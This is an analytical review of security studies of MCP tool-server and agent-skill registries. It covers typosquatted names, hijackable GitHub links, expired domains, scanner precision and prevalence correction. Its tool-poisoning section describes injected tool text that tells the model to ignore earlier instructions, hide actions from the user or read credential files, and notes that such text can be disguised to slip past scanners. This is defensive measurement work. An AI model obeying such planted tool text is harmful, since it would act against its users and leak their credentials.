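In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, a later version of their registry study, Li and Gao (2025) searched the same 67,057 entries for both problems. Of the six registries, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP rely on links to GitHub, while Smithery and npm store the servers' files themselves.

Tool servers on npm often have names like `firecrawl-mcp`, but npm enforces no convention, so an attacker could publish `firecrawl-mcp-server` and look just as official. Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these developers may be honest, since several people can write a server for the same service. Li and Gao didn't check the groups for malware.

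Package detectors may miss this pair of names. The longer name has seven extra characters, well beyond a Levenshtein threshold of two. ConfuGuard also treats a length difference above 30% as a sign that two names are unrelated, and here the difference is at least 35%. Its vector comparison might still find the pair, but nobody appears to have tested it on tool servers. Skills also have name collisions, at a much larger scale.

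Attackers can exploit links to abandoned GitHub accounts in the same way as expired domains. The 304 hijackable listings mentioned earlier all pointed to accounts that had changed their names. Li and Gao also found 1,379 dead links, including 212 to accounts that no longer existed and whose names anyone could register. Together these 516 listings are about 1% of the entries in the four link-based registries, though some may be the same server listed in several places. For 139 of the 304 listings with renamed accounts, the registry also had a newer listing under the developer's current account name, so users could see both and pick the one an attacker could take over. A few developers had also published working GitHub access tokens in their setup examples.

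The study's best-known number, 833 vulnerable servers, counts servers with a different problem, unintentional flaws in their code. Li and Gao downloaded the servers from the four link-based registries and ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for dangerous patterns. They then checked whether the suspicious code belonged to a tool that an agent could call. One server, for example, passed a tool's input straight to a Python function that runs any text as code. They found 377 vulnerable servers in mcp.so, 148 in MCP Market, 151 in MCP Store and 157 in Pulse MCP.

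The 833 is the sum of these counts, so it may include duplicates. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the 377 servers from mcp.so by hand and confirmed 37, a precision of 90%. Because the sample is small, the true precision for mcp.so could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%, and it may differ in the other registries. They didn't estimate how many vulnerable servers the search missed. The search covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and it couldn't extract tools that a program adds while running.

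The 1.2% obtained by dividing 833 by 67,057 isn't a valid prevalence, because the total includes two registries outside this search and many servers that it couldn't analyse. Li and Gao report 4.44% for mcp.so, which is 377 divided by 8,484, and describe the 8,484 as the number of extracted tools. If that description is accurate, the share of servers with a flaw must be higher, since one server often has several tools.

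### What name rules and domain checks achieved

In December 2017 npm began rejecting new packages whose names differ from existing ones only in punctuation. npm's *New Package Moniker rules* explains that the registry removes dots, dashes and underscores before comparing names, so nobody can publish `reactnative` when `react-native` exists. The announcement doesn't include a count of blocked packages or a comparison of attacks before and after the rule. PyPI also introduced a narrow rule in 2017, which according to LWN blocks new packages named after modules in Python's standard library.

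npm's rule doesn't cover misspellings or added words, so attackers still have plenty of names to choose from. *typosquatting in package managers* lists `lodas`, `lodah` and `1odash` as registered names, though not necessarily malicious ones. Thousands of older packages had capital letters in their names, and CPS-VO's *Npm Packages Vulnerable to Old-School Weapon* reports that for years npm didn't stop people from publishing lower-case copies. Sonatype's 91% is consistent with attackers shifting to names that the rules allow, but without comparable figures from before 2017 it can't show that the rules caused a shift.

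Reserved namespaces, such as npm's scopes, give stronger protection to users who know the right owner, because an outsider can't publish under `@cicada/` without access to the owner's account. A user who doesn't know the owner can still mistake a similar name for the right one. ConfuGuard found a malicious package on Maven under the owner name `io.github.leetcrunch` that copied one from `com.github.scribejava` and contained password-stealing code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to tool servers, recommends that registries verify publishers and clearly separate official servers from community ones. It gives no count of attacks prevented by either measure.

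The best figures on expired domains come from PyPI's check, which *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes. An expired domain usually passes through a grace period of up to 45 days, then a 30-day redemption period in which the owner can still recover it for a higher fee. If the owner doesn't, the domain becomes available to others five days after that period ends. PyPI checks domains daily, and when one enters the redemption period, it stops treating addresses there as verified and no longer sends password resets to them. PyPI removed verified status from more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025, about 1,500 of them in the first batch. npm runs a similar check and also disables password resets, but its documentation doesn't include the number of accounts affected.

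The count of 1,800 addresses doesn't measure prevented attacks. Attackers may not have planned to buy most of those domains, and accounts active since the start of 2024 already had two-factor authentication. PyPI published no comparison of takeovers before and after the change. But the check closes a route that an attacker had already used, and that earlier attack is more direct evidence of risk than a count of suspicious names. PyPI still can't detect a domain that is transferred without expiring, and an attacker who controls a maintainer's email may also control other accounts that PyPI accepts as proof of identity during recovery.

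Tool-server registries could copy this approach for GitHub links. GitHub makes a deleted account's name available again after 90 days, so a registry that checked its links every week would have time to remove the listing before anyone else could claim the name. Li and Gao's tool, MCPInspect, makes this check when a user is about to install a server. An attacker may have taken over the link by then, in which case it works again and passes the check.

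## The official MCP registry in August 2026

Checking links can catch a listing that an attacker could take over, but it doesn't show what code is behind a working listing or how often that listing changes. *Same Name, Different Server*, Obada Kraishan's census of the official MCP registry, measured both. In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded every entry, covering 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. The results help estimate *q*, the probability of a flaw, but not *n*, the number of installations.

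### From 21,643 listings to 14,353 scanned servers

The registry stores no code, so Kraishan followed each listing's link to GitHub and downloaded the source there. This process eliminated a third of the servers from the analysis.

| Step | Servers lost | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the registry | – | 21,643 |
| No usable GitHub link | 4,453 | 17,190 |
| Repository no longer available | 2,548 | 14,642 |
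| No suitable files within the download limits | 263 | 14,379 |
| Other access problems | 26 | 14,353 |

Kraishan left the missing servers out of the calculations instead of counting them as clean, so the percentages describe only servers with public code. The registry also accepts closed-source servers, which may be better or worse. Even when a remote server has public code, its operator may be running different code.

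The scan downloaded at most 40 files per repository and 200 KB per file, giving priority to code that starts a server or handles its tools. It could therefore miss flaws elsewhere in a large project. The 14,353 servers came from only 13,051 repositories, so a single flawed repository can count several times.

### Correcting for false alarms

The scanner searches for 31 text patterns, grouped into eight kinds of weakness. The most common kind, unauthenticated network exposure, covers settings that accept connections from any machine on the network, turn off authentication or let any website read the server's replies. The scanner flagged 2,183 servers (15.2%) for at least one weakness and 1,599 (11.1%) for a high-severity one, meaning one that gives an attacker direct access if they can reach it.

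Because pattern matches are often wrong, Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand from each of the seven kinds that had any, with at most one per server. For network exposure, 30 of the 42 were real (71% precision). For command injection, where outside text can run as a command, only seven were real. A single line of code can show that a server accepts connections from anywhere, but finding a command injection requires tracing where text goes, which a pattern search can't do.

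The correction multiplies the observed share by the precision:

**corrected prevalence = (servers flagged ÷ servers scanned) × precision**

For network exposure, this gives 1,373 ÷ 14,353 = 9.57%, and 9.57% × 30/42 = 6.83%, which lowers the estimated number of exposed servers from 1,373 to about 980. For command injection, it gives 152 ÷ 14,353 = 1.06%, and 1.06% × 7/42 = 0.18%, which lowers the estimated number of affected servers from 152 to about 25.

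| Weakness | Severity | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | High | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | Low | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches any address it receives | Medium | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | High | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Broader access than needed | Medium | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
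| Unsafe handling of passwords and keys | Medium | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Passes the user's credentials to another service | High | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | High | 0% | – | – |

Adding the corrected shares for network exposure, command injection and passed-on credentials gives a corrected high-severity total of about 7.6%. Adding them is reasonable because few servers have more than one of these weaknesses. Before correction, the three shares add up to 11.3%, barely more than the 11.1% of servers flagged for at least one. Nearly three quarters of the drop after correction comes from network exposure. The check for it has fairly good precision, but it raises so many alerts that its false alarms outnumber those from the other two checks combined.

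The 7.6% is uncertain, and several of the errors make it too low. Only 42 findings were checked, so the corrected share for network exposure alone could plausibly be from 5.4% to 7.9%. One person did all the labelling, so we don't know how often a second reviewer would have disagreed. Kraishan also counted undecidable cases as false alarms, which can lower the estimate. The formula also applies the precision of a single finding to a whole server. A server with three alerts of the same kind has the flaw if any of them is real, which is more likely than one particular alert being real. The scanner produced about 1.9 findings for each combination of server and weakness.

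Flaws the scanner missed could matter more. Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had passed and found a real problem in two of them, a miss rate of 1.7%. That rate is per file, and the scan covered about 19 files per repository. If missed problems occurred independently, about 27% of repositories would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, since problems tend to cluster in the same projects, and an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. But it is still possible that the census missed more flawed servers than it found.

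Kraishan didn't run any of the servers, so a flagged setting might be harmless behind a firewall. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers on the public internet and found that 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a common system for granting access to an account. Some public servers, such as one that provides weather forecasts, may not need a login. The two figures are compatible because they describe different groups of servers, and Kraishan's includes many local ones that never accept network connections.

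A server's listed connection method can help the registry identify risky servers without scanning them. Among servers that listed SSE, a connection method MCP has deprecated, 44.2% had a high-severity finding, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement and 9.3% of those with no remote address. These figures are uncorrected, and only 308 servers listed SSE.

### How often listings change

To measure silent drift, Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses in consecutive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had silent drift. The remaining changes openly added or removed a package or address.

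Most silent drift consists of new descriptions, which 36.4% of the servers had. These are the registry's summaries of at most 100 characters, not the tool descriptions the model reads. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti's study of the same registry, reports that some publishers included the number of tools in the summary, so adding a tool can count as silent drift. The 40.6% figure is therefore a poor measure of danger.

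It also excludes the majority of servers, which have only one version. Across the whole registry, about 17% of servers had silent drift and 21% had any of the changes Kraishan counted. The 21% is close to Bharti's finding that 24.8% of servers changed anything in their registry entry over 89 days. The most active 5% of servers in Bharti's data produced 61% of the changes. Kraishan's shares may be slightly low, because the census compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions, while 72,606 records for 21,643 servers should produce 50,963 pairs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

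Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. This doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a user's review at installation is typically out of date the same day, because the time is measured from when the publisher first lists the server, not from when someone installs it. Publishers may just be correcting new listings. Bharti followed one group of new servers and found that the rate of change fell from 20.2 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth week. For a server already in the registry, the chance of a new description within 30 days was about 3.3%.

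Servers with silent drift were more likely to have a high-severity finding, with an odds ratio of 2.96. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. If 8% of stable servers had a finding, their odds would be 0.08 ÷ 0.92, or 0.087. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of 0.257 for drifting servers, which is a probability of about 20%. Drifting servers would then be about 2.5 times as likely to have a finding, which is lower than the odds ratio.

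Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the drift and the flaws. Project size could also explain part of the link, since large projects may publish more versions and give the scanner more code to match. The odds ratio doesn't adjust for size or number of versions. Silent drift is still useful for deciding which servers to inspect first, because anyone can measure it from the registry alone.

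### Why a migration looks like a takeover

The most worrying kind of drift is a change of host. Kraishan found 370 servers (4.2% of those with several versions) that kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. A few servers publish new versions constantly, but limiting each server to 20 comparisons hardly changed the result. Most of these moves are probably routine, and Kraishan doesn't claim that any were malicious.

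Researchers can count how often servers in the registry change address, because published records are immutable and the old addresses stay on file. But they can't tell from a record whether the server's owner agreed to the change. When a weather server moves to a new hosting company, for example, its owner signs in to the registry and publishes a version with the new address. An attacker who had stolen the owner's account would do the same, and the new record would look no different.

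The registry's check on a server's name doesn't cover its remote address, as MCP Registry's *remote servers* explains. A server named after `example.com` can therefore point to a different domain. Several listings can also use the same address, so sharing one with a trusted server proves nothing about the publisher.

An attacker can also take over a remote server without changing anything in the registry. If the domain in the server's address expires, the next buyer can answer requests from every client that still uses it. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found expired domains among 15,465 listed servers. OX also found hosts that used consumer tunnels, which are services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet. Kraishan's count of 370 doesn't include such takeovers.

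Kraishan recommends that applications remember a server's host and ask the user again if it changes. This would rarely interrupt users, since the census found only 441 host changes across the registry in about eleven months. The check wouldn't catch someone who buys an expired domain, because the host name stays the same.

The registry's entries don't contain tool definitions, so it doesn't show when those definitions change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive releases of tool servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1% by the latest version. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the same seven tools gave responses that differed from their original ones, although no server's reported version number had changed. A changed response may just reflect new data from an outside service.

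*ProbeID* also tested a way to catch such changes. When a trusted server turned malicious in a simulated attack, verifying the identity of tools reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. The test used only 16 tasks, so it shows that the method can work but not how well it would work across the registry.

### Stars and verification badges

People who can't check a server's code may judge it by its GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Kraishan found almost no relationship between a server's stars and its number of findings (a rank correlation of 0.008, where 1 is perfect agreement). But popular projects tend to be larger, and larger projects have more code that can trigger the scanner. Kraishan therefore also compared servers while holding size, age and a few other features constant. Each one-unit increase in ln(stars + 1) multiplied the odds of a high-severity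 finding by 0.78, which gives a server with 1,000 stars about a fifth of the odds of a similar server with none.

This difference is considerable but of limited use to someone choosing between servers of different sizes. In the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had a high-severity finding before correction, compared with 11.1% overall. The share was highest in the second-least popular tenth, at 18.6%. Kraishan suggests that these servers are visible enough to attract users but not reviewers. That explanation is unlikely, because about half of the scanned servers (7,156) had no stars. The lowest tenths therefore contain equally unpopular servers, and any difference between them depends on how the analysis ordered the ties.

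TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* tested the same idea on 9,695 servers from GitHub and three other directories. The average number of security issues per server was similar at every level of popularity, and similar for verified and unverified servers. TrendAI sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free signals like these don't predict security, but Kraishan's data support the same conclusion for stars.

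The result for badges is harder to interpret. Directories use "verified" to mean different things. Some inspect the code, while others confirm the owner or look at stars and visitor numbers. Combining these badges could hide one kind that works. Confirming the owner also doesn't involve checking the code, though it could still protect users from imitations, an effect TrendAI's test didn't measure.

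Stars are more useful for estimating *n* than *q*. If popular servers have flaws about as often as others, their flaws reach more people. TrendAI describes one server with more than 100 stars whose tools ran text they received as Python code. A registry with a limited budget could therefore reasonably audit popular servers first, though users shouldn't treat popularity as evidence of safety.

### How the population affects the result

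Kraishan counted every listing with usable code, however trivial. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, tried to filter out the worthless ones first. Between July and September 2025 they collected 16,950 server entries from six marketplaces and discarded 8,890 (52.4%) as placeholders, unmodified copies, abandoned projects or similar. They checked 500 entries by hand and found the filter was right for 93.5%.

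The exact share depends on exclusion rules that Guo and colleagues don't seem to have applied consistently. One rule excludes projects with no changes for twelve months, yet they report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. They also give a slightly different number of discarded entries elsewhere. About half is a fair summary, and it matches Afsar's later finding that roughly half of a random sample of local servers would start.

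If the official registry contains a similar share of empty projects, Kraishan's prevalence figures are probably too low for servers that people can actually use. An empty project adds to the number of servers scanned but contains little for the scanner to flag. In the extreme case where half the scanned servers were empty and had no flaws, the 7.6% figure would rise to about 15% among the rest. But the official registry may have fewer empty entries than the marketplaces because publishers must register their own servers.

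Remote servers also disappear quickly. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. In *Exposed by Design*, 41.6% of confirmed servers were gone about three days later. A single-day count like Kraishan's therefore includes many servers that won't last. It also doesn't show how long the flawed ones stay online, which is needed for *d*.

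*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) covered more popular servers. It started with 1,899 servers collected in March 2025, but removed projects with fewer than ten stars and analysed only 583. Other papers, including Kraishan's, give its sample size as 1,899. SonarQube, a general-purpose code checker, found vulnerabilities in 42 of the 583 servers (7.2%).

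| Study | Data collected | Servers analysed | What it counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | March 2025 | 583 | Vulnerabilities found by SonarQube | 7.2% |
| TrendAI | November 2025 to March 2026 | 9,695 | Issues other than missing authentication alone | 23.3% |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | 14,353 | High-severity weaknesses, corrected | About 7.6% |

The similarity between 7.2% and 7.6% is a coincidence. The most common problem in the 2025 study was passwords and keys left in the code, which affected 3.6% of servers. Kraishan puts unsafe handling of passwords and keys at 0.26% and doesn't include it in the high-severity total. Network exposure makes up most of Kraishan's total but only a small part of the 2025 study's total.

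The share of servers with security issues depends heavily on what counts as an issue. TrendAI's audit found issues in 5,832 servers, or 60%. TrendAI then excluded 3,573 whose only problem was missing authentication, which left 23%. Comparing two studies can't show whether tool servers are getting safer unless both use the same population, definition and scanner.

### No obvious tool poisoning

Kraishan's scanner found no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. The paper calculates from this that the true share is probably below 0.027%. But the scanner looked for poisoning only in tool definitions, which it could extract from just 4,238 repositories, about a third of the total. Applying the same calculation to those repositories raises the upper limit to about 0.09%.

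Both limits hold only if the scanner detects poisoning in the text it checks. Its patterns match phrases that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide something from the user or read a file of credentials before doing anything else. They would probably catch a copy of a published demonstration, but an attacker could avoid them by disguising the text or presenting the theft as a normal setup step. The search also misses descriptions that a server generates while running, and those of a remote server whose operator has changed the code. Because the scanner flagged nothing, Kraishan could not measure its precision for this kind of attack.

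Other scanners have reported more. Hasan and colleagues ran a specialised scanner, mcp-scan, on a random sample from their 583 servers. It worked on 73 and flagged possible poisoning in four of them (5.5%). With so few cases, the share among their popular servers could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, even if all four alerts were correct. TrendAI lists 185 cases of prompt injection, in which text from a server can change what the agent does. It classifies them as malicious behaviour, but an honest server can also have this problem if it passes on unchecked text from outside. The evidence suggests that copies of the published attacks are rare in the registry, but estimates of how common better-hidden attacks are rely on scanners whose results conflict.

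## How far security scanners can be trusted

Most prevalence figures for tool servers come from scanners, so any scanner errors carry over into the figures. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) looked for these errors in their MCPZoo, the largest collection of tool servers so far. They gathered 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were unique. A group of AI agents worked out what each server needed, tried to build a running program from its source code, read the error messages and tried again. A server passed only if it answered real protocol requests, and more than 37,000 did.

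Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, but fewer than half of the alerts in a sample that Chen and colleagues checked by hand were real. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

A scanner that runs many checks can easily flag most clean servers. If it runs 20 checks that each wrongly flag 15% of clean servers, and the errors are independent, 96% of clean servers will get at least one alert. A scanner that treats ordinary abilities, such as network access, as risks will also flag many clean servers.

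Halving the 96.89% would be wrong, though, because a server has a problem if even one of its alerts is real. If a server has five alerts, each with an independent 40% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 92%. The rate of false alerts is a reason to distrust the 96.89%, but it doesn't give the correct figure.

### From 17,558 reported flaws to 93

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, checked how reliable an AI model's vulnerability reports were. Both work for TrendAI, the security company behind the earlier test of stars and badges. An agent based on Google's Gemini read the code of about 19,000 server repositories and reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. The researchers then asked the same model to remove anything unproven, which left just over 15,000. A second agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed a random sample of 2,287 of these and kept 438. The researchers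 confirmed by hand that 93 of those were exploitable.

That is 4.1% of the sampled reports. In 56% of the 438 cases, the agent had missed the context. It reported, for example, that an attacker could change a database through a flaw in a server that already let users change it. It also reported missing authentication in 17% of cases, although it had been told to ignore this. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

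Oliveira and Fiser apply the 4.1% to all 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 are vulnerable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But the 4.1% is a share of reports, not of repositories. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 reports the sample came from gives about 610 vulnerabilities. The 93 confirmed vulnerabilities appear to come from 68 repositories, so the total would be at most about 450 vulnerable repositories, or 2.3% of the 19,000.

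Missed flaws would raise that number. Nobody checked the 1,849 reports that the second agent rejected, or looked for flaws that the first agent never reported. The top of the published range assumes that the second agent missed 40% of real flaws.

### Estimating true prevalence

Correcting a scanner's results for both false alarms and missed cases requires two rates. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of flawed servers that the scanner flags. *Specificity* is the share of clean servers that it passes. If a share *p* of all servers is flawed, the share flagged is:

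**observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)**

The first term is the real cases and the second is the false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the standard estimate of true prevalence, which epidemiologists also use for medical tests:

**p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose 100 of 10,000 servers are flawed, and a scanner has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 80 flawed servers and 297 clean ones, which together make up 3.77% of all servers. A researcher who knows both rates exactly can use them to recover the true share of flawed servers, 1%. The table shows how the estimate changes if one of the rates is slightly wrong.

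| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 97% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 97% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 97% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 98% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 96% | −0.3% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity hardly changes the estimated share of flawed servers, but a one-point error in specificity more than doubles it or makes it negative, because one percent of the 9,900 clean servers is 99 servers, about as many as are actually flawed. If 40% of the servers were flawed, the same one-point errors would only move the estimate between 39% and 41%.

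Measuring a specificity of 97% to within one point takes about 1,100 clean servers, and one point is still too much uncertainty when the flaw is rare. Checking the flagged servers directly to measure precision is more practical. *Same Name, Different Server* did this for the official registry, but the method doesn't count flawed servers that the scanner missed.

The formula also fails when a scanner is no better than chance. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner for tool servers, using only its built-in text rules. The scanner caught 15.9% of attacks and wrongly flagged 16.3% of harmless cases. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 99.6%, so the denominator is −0.4%, which is too close to zero to give a meaningful result.

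### Eleven detectors for npm malware

Researchers have tested scanners for npm packages more thoroughly. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware. The results can be used to calculate each tool's specificity, and then its precision in a registry where one package in 1,000 is malicious.

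| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | 93.8% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 6% |
| GuardDog | 89.9% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 4% |
| GENIE | 46.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 32% |
| Packj (without running the code) | 98.7% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 0.1% |

Nearly half of the packages in the test were malicious, so false alarms had little effect on precision. In the hypothetical registry, about 94% of the alerts from IntelGuard, the best tool overall, would be false. The real figure may be lower, because popular packages tend to be larger and trigger more false alarms than typical ones.

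The tools differ mainly in how much evidence they require before flagging a package. Malware and harmless packages use many of the same functions. For example, a function that starts another program can run a build tool or give an attacker control of the computer. Packj flags any package that uses one of 56 listed functions, so it catches almost all malware but also flags most harmless packages. One of GENIE's rules for data theft requires at least three kinds of system information to go to the same destination, so it misses thefts of only one or two kinds.

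IntelGuard gives a language model examples of known malware to compare with the code being scanned. Another tool, SocketAI, used the same model without such examples and found only 44% of the malware. Guo and colleagues blame this partly on a step in which SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its own findings.

A scanner's sensitivity can also change even if the scanner itself doesn't. One version of a machine-learning detector called SAP caught 87% of the malware from 2021 but only 39% of the malware from 2023. Attackers had switched to shorter, plainer code that looked more like the code in an ordinary package.

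The test may overstate how well some of the tools perform. To confirm that a package was malicious, three experts examined the parts of its code flagged by two of the tested tools, GuardDog and OSSGadget. If both tools flagged the wrong code, the experts could have excluded a malicious package that would otherwise have counted as a miss for GuardDog. The test also included only malware that had already been discovered, and undiscovered malware may be harder to detect.

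### Three scanners on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports three scanners' results for 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners.

| Scanner | What it inspects | Skills flagged | Flagged by no other scanner |
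|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 1,821 |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in text and code | 4,434 (6.6%) | 805 |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and the access a skill asks for, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) | 26,527 |

In the registry, 35,600 skills (52.8%) were flagged by at least one scanner. All three scanners flagged only 468 (0.69%), and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. This low overlap partly reflects differences in how often each scanner raises a flag. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of the registry and accounted for 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner. Static analysis flagged no more than 6.6% of the skills, so the three scanners could not all have flagged more than that.

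The scanners also overlap less because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in files, but only about 20% of the skills in the data include any files besides the main instructions. SkillSpector warns about what a skill could do with its access, even when the skill has a good reason for that access. For example, one skill uses the login session already on the computer to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it the highest risk score, 100, while the registry classed it as clean. Both results can be right, since the skill discloses what it does but would be dangerous if someone tampered with it.

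The release has no human labels, so it is harder to tell from this data which scanner is most accurate. Each skill has a verdict from ClawScan, the registry's automated review, which used the language model GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of skills. ClawScan classed 61.9% of skills as clean, 37.8% as suspicious and 0.3% as malicious.

ClawScan receives the three scanners' results before it decides, so using its verdicts to grade the scanners is circular. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawScan called malicious, but ClawScan may have based some of those verdicts on VirusTotal's flags. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the skills that ClawScan called suspicious. Koc and colleagues warn that SkillSpector and ClawScan may agree because both use language models, which can make the same mistakes. The overlap figures aren't circular, since they compare the scanners only with each other.

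### Why overlap can't reveal missed cases

It is tempting to use the overlap between two scanners to estimate how many cases both missed. Ecologists do something similar to count fish. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the second catch contains a tenth of the marked fish, it probably contains about a tenth of all the fish in the lake. For two scanners, the estimate is:

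**total cases = (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both**

Estimating the total number of cases from the overlap between two scanners works only if both search for the same thing, make independent errors and raise no false alarms. Suppose scanner A finds every server with malware, 100 in all, and scanner B finds every server with an exposed password, also 100. Five servers have both problems. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives 100 × 100 / 5 = 2,000 cases, but only 195 servers are affected, and the scanners found all of them. The estimate is too high because the overlap is small when scanners look for different problems, even if neither misses anything.

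For ClawHub, the formula estimates 39,535 bad skills, or 59% of the registry, when applied to VirusTotal and static analysis. The estimate is 62% for static analysis and SkillSpector, and 77% for VirusTotal and SkillSpector. Two scanners that rely on the same model or the same list of known malware would produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low, because they would miss the same cases and their overlap would be large.

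### What a labelled sample needs

A labelled sample is a set of items that people have classified without relying on the scanner under test. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) made one from 180 ClawHub skills, including 100 that no scanner had flagged. Two reviewers labelled the skills separately, without seeing the scanners' results, and then settled their disagreements. They decided that 69 skills deserved a flag, meaning that a person should look at them more closely.

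The registry's language-model scanner had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 81%. Static analysis had 22% and 95%, and VirusTotal had 25% and 85%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, an estimated 24% deserved a flag. VirusTotal's sensitivity is low partly because it is designed to detect malware, and many skills that deserve a closer look contain none.

These rates can't correct the figures for the whole registry. VirusTotal flagged about 8% of ClawHub's skills in June 2026, for which the formula gives a prevalence of about −80%. The language-model scanner's results give about 40%. The first estimate is negative because VirusTotal wrongly flagged about 15% of the clean skills in the test, nearly twice the share it flagged in the whole registry. The uncertainty in its measured specificity is too small to explain that difference. The test sample came from 276 skills whose files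 exactly matched an archived copy from March, and Xiong and Zhang limit their rates to that group. Correcting the registry's figures would require a random sample of the whole registry.

Tests on other collections of skills show how much the results depend on the sample. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined malicious skills from 11 sources and trained detectors on them. On sources left out of training, their best detector still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones.

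*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports much better results. With the strongest language models, its scanner scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. The false-positive rate varied widely between models, so better models may solve much of the specificity problem. But the scanner's developers also built the test. F1 also depends on the share of malicious skills in the test, so the score doesn't show what share of alerts would be real in a registry.

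A scanner's measured sensitivity also depends on the mix of attacks in the sample. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, found that their scanner caught 93% of skills that steal data but none of the 11 that delete a user's files, because the deletion commands look like ordinary cleanup. The same scanner would score higher on a sample with a larger share of data theft. Researchers should estimate sensitivity separately for each kind of attack or flaw.

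Labelling a skill harmless requires as much care as labelling it malicious. Wang and colleagues started with 48,217 supposedly harmless skills but accepted only 2,251, because for most of the others the main evidence was weak, such as a scanner finding nothing. Treating that result as proof that a skill is harmless would hide the malicious skills that scanners miss. Wang and colleagues also found 34 skills that one source had labelled malicious and another harmless.

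An attack that works in a test is stronger evidence of an accidental flaw than an opinion about the code. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that traces how outside text moves through a server's code, then tries to exploit any suspected flaw while the server runs. It raised no false alarms on the harmless servers in its test. A failed attack isn't enough to label a server clean, though, because the tool missed some kinds of flaw it wasn't built to detect, including SQL injection, the most common type among Trend's 93 confirmed cases.

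The sample also has to include enough unflagged servers. In the earlier example, the scanner passed 9,623 servers, 20 of them flawed, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one flawed server. If reviewers found none, the true number among the 9,623 could still plausibly be as high as 58. Reviewers could improve the estimate by checking a larger share of the servers with risky features, such as the ability to run commands, and giving each of those servers less weight. Because attacks and scanners change, reviewers would also have to label new servers regularly and record which version of the scanner they tested.

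## Dependencies among 1.43 million agent skills

Many skills tell the agent to install a package, load another skill or connect to an outside service such as a tool server, and a reviewer who checks only the skill itself can miss a flaw in one of these dependencies. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mapped the dependencies of 1,434,046 skills. They took a snapshot on 6 June 2026 of SkillsMP, a site that indexes public skill files on GitHub, and downloaded 87.4% of the skills it listed. The results show which skills could fail together but, like other counts of listings, they don't show *n*, the number of installations.

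### Recovering dependencies from prose

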